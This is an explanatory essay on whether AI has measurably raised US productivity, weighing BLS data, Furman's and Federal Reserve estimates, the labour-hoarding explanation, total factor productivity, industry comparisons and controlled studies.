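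The national figures offer little support for this view. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, productivity grew by 3.0% in 2024 and 2.1% in 2025, even though many more people were using AI in 2025. A difference between two years could easily be noise, and the J-curve allows for delays. But the J-curve predicts low measured productivity at first and high productivity later, which is hard to test unless its supporters say in advance when the change should come.

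In *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, 冯 (2026) reports for the Chinese news outlet Yicai that Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, thinks AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. Productivity rose by about 14% from late 2019 to mid-2026, compared with the 10% it would have gained at its old rate of 1.5% a year. On Furman's estimate, AI therefore explains about an eighth of the extra growth. He expects productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% to 2.5% a year, but not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

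Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about AI's effect so far. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, they judge that its effect on national productivity has been small and that the recent pickup mostly reflects factors that predate generative AI. AI use is growing rapidly, but most companies still don't use it intensively, if at all. The economists nevertheless think large and lasting productivity effects are likely in the future.

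### Did companies just shed spare workers?

Luck's CSIS analysis offers an alternative explanation, *labour hoarding*. On this account, companies kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover. As they later let workers go or stopped replacing them, output per hour rose without any new technology. Labour input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than in 2013–2019, while output growth barely changed. In the boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose from about 3% to 5% a year.

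Labour hoarding would produce a level shift, because companies can only release their spare workers once. After that, productivity growth should return to its old rate. This matters for government budgets because, in February 2026, official US forecasters began to include productivity gains from AI. Luck estimates that if the whole labour-driven part of the speed-up proves temporary, the government will borrow about $2.2 trillion more over ten years.

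If companies were keeping more workers than they needed, productivity should have been below its trend before they cut staff. Whether it was depends again on the base period. In mid-2022, productivity was slightly above a path that starts in late 2019 and grows by 1.5% a year, but about 1% below a path that grows by 2%. By mid-2026, it was 3.7% above the slower path and within half a percent of the faster one. Labour hoarding can explain the recent rise as a recovery if the trend was already 2% before the pandemic. If the trend was 1.5%, either companies must now have fewer workers than they normally need, or something else must have raised productivity.

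Luck also says that hours are now falling, but the Bureau's index of hours in non-farm businesses rose by about 0.9% between late 2022 and mid-2026. Such slow growth fits a slowdown in hiring better than a wave of job cuts.

Luck's other main evidence is a measure of total factor productivity from the San Francisco Fed. Labour productivity can grow because each worker has more equipment, or because the economy uses its workers and equipment better. Total factor productivity measures only the second. The *utilisation-adjusted* version also removes the effect of using existing workers and machines more intensively. It grew by 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5%.

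*AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026) cites growth of only 0.2% from the same source, so its figure isn't separate evidence. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, did his own calculation and also found that total factor productivity didn't drive the gains of 2024 and 2025.

A flat year of total factor productivity is good evidence that AI hasn't yet made the economy much more efficient overall. It doesn't rule out an effect through investment, because data centres and software can raise output per hour by giving workers more capital. Labour productivity also grew faster than total factor productivity from mid-1996, early in the last boom. If statisticians are missing the value of companies' investment in AI, as the J-curve implies, they are underestimating total factor productivity too.

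### Why compare industries and companies?

Even if we were certain that the national series had a break, we couldn't tell what caused it, because too much changed at about the same time. The Cleveland Fed lists easing supply problems, remote work, new businesses and workers changing jobs as possible reasons for faster growth around 2023. The date would also be very imprecise. For a rise of 1.2 points in average growth and quarterly noise of 2 points, Bai's formula gives a 95% interval of nearly eight years on each side of the estimated break date. Since companies adopt AI gradually, its effect may not have a single starting date.

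Comparing industries removes influences that affect all of them equally. If AI caused the speed-up, productivity growth should have risen more in industries that use AI heavily than in those that don't.

The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) compares one such industry, the information sector, with the whole economy. The sector includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. The figures are growth in output per worker, in per cent a year.

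| Period | Information sector | Whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2026 | 7.68 | 1.22 |
| Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 13.70 | 2.17 |

Recent growth in the information sector was 6 percentage points above its long-run average, compared with only 1 point for the whole economy. But the sector grew 6.3 times as fast as the economy both recently and over the long run, so its relative lead hasn't changed. The recent figures cover a single year, and the St. Louis Fed chose to start its graph in 2024, when AI tools were becoming popular.

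Even if productivity growth in this sector has really accelerated, the cause could be building AI rather than using it. A new data centre adds a lot of output and few workers, so it raises the sector's productivity even if AI makes nobody else more productive. The sector employs only 1.8% of US workers, though it produces a larger share of output. If that share is 6%, an extra 6 points of productivity growth in the sector would add roughly 0.4 points to national productivity growth. Because the sector is a small part of the economy, faster research inside AI companies may not have much direct effect on the national figures either.

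Luck made a broader comparison using six measures of how exposed each industry is to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None of the six measures predicted which industries' productivity growth rose through 2024, or which industries cut back most on labour after 2022. The amount of labour an industry had hoarded did predict the cutbacks, even when Luck included the AI measures in the same regression.

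This is the best evidence against a large early effect of AI, but the industry data end in 2024, so they don't cover the much more capable AI agents that companies have adopted since. A comparison of industries can also miss benefits that spread across all of them, and it can mislead if the industries that use AI most differ in other ways, such as how many people they hired during the pandemic.

Company data can show smaller effects. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at US companies and found that AI use was widespread but shallow. The executives reported productivity gains and expected larger ones, but the measured gains were smaller than they perceived. The gains came mainly from innovation and higher demand, not cost cutting.

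National averages can also hide large differences between companies. Furman divides companies into three groups. Some have hired people to work out how to use AI and are less productive for now, most don't yet use it on a large scale, and perhaps 10% have already made large gains. A survey taken at one time can't show whether AI made those companies productive or whether productive companies adopted it sooner.

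Controlled studies can separate the two, but their results vary with the task. Frey cites one study in which an AI assistant made customer-support workers about 14% more productive, and a randomised trial in which AI tools made experienced software developers about 19% slower. The trial used tools from early 2025, so its result is already a poor guide to the effect of current tools.
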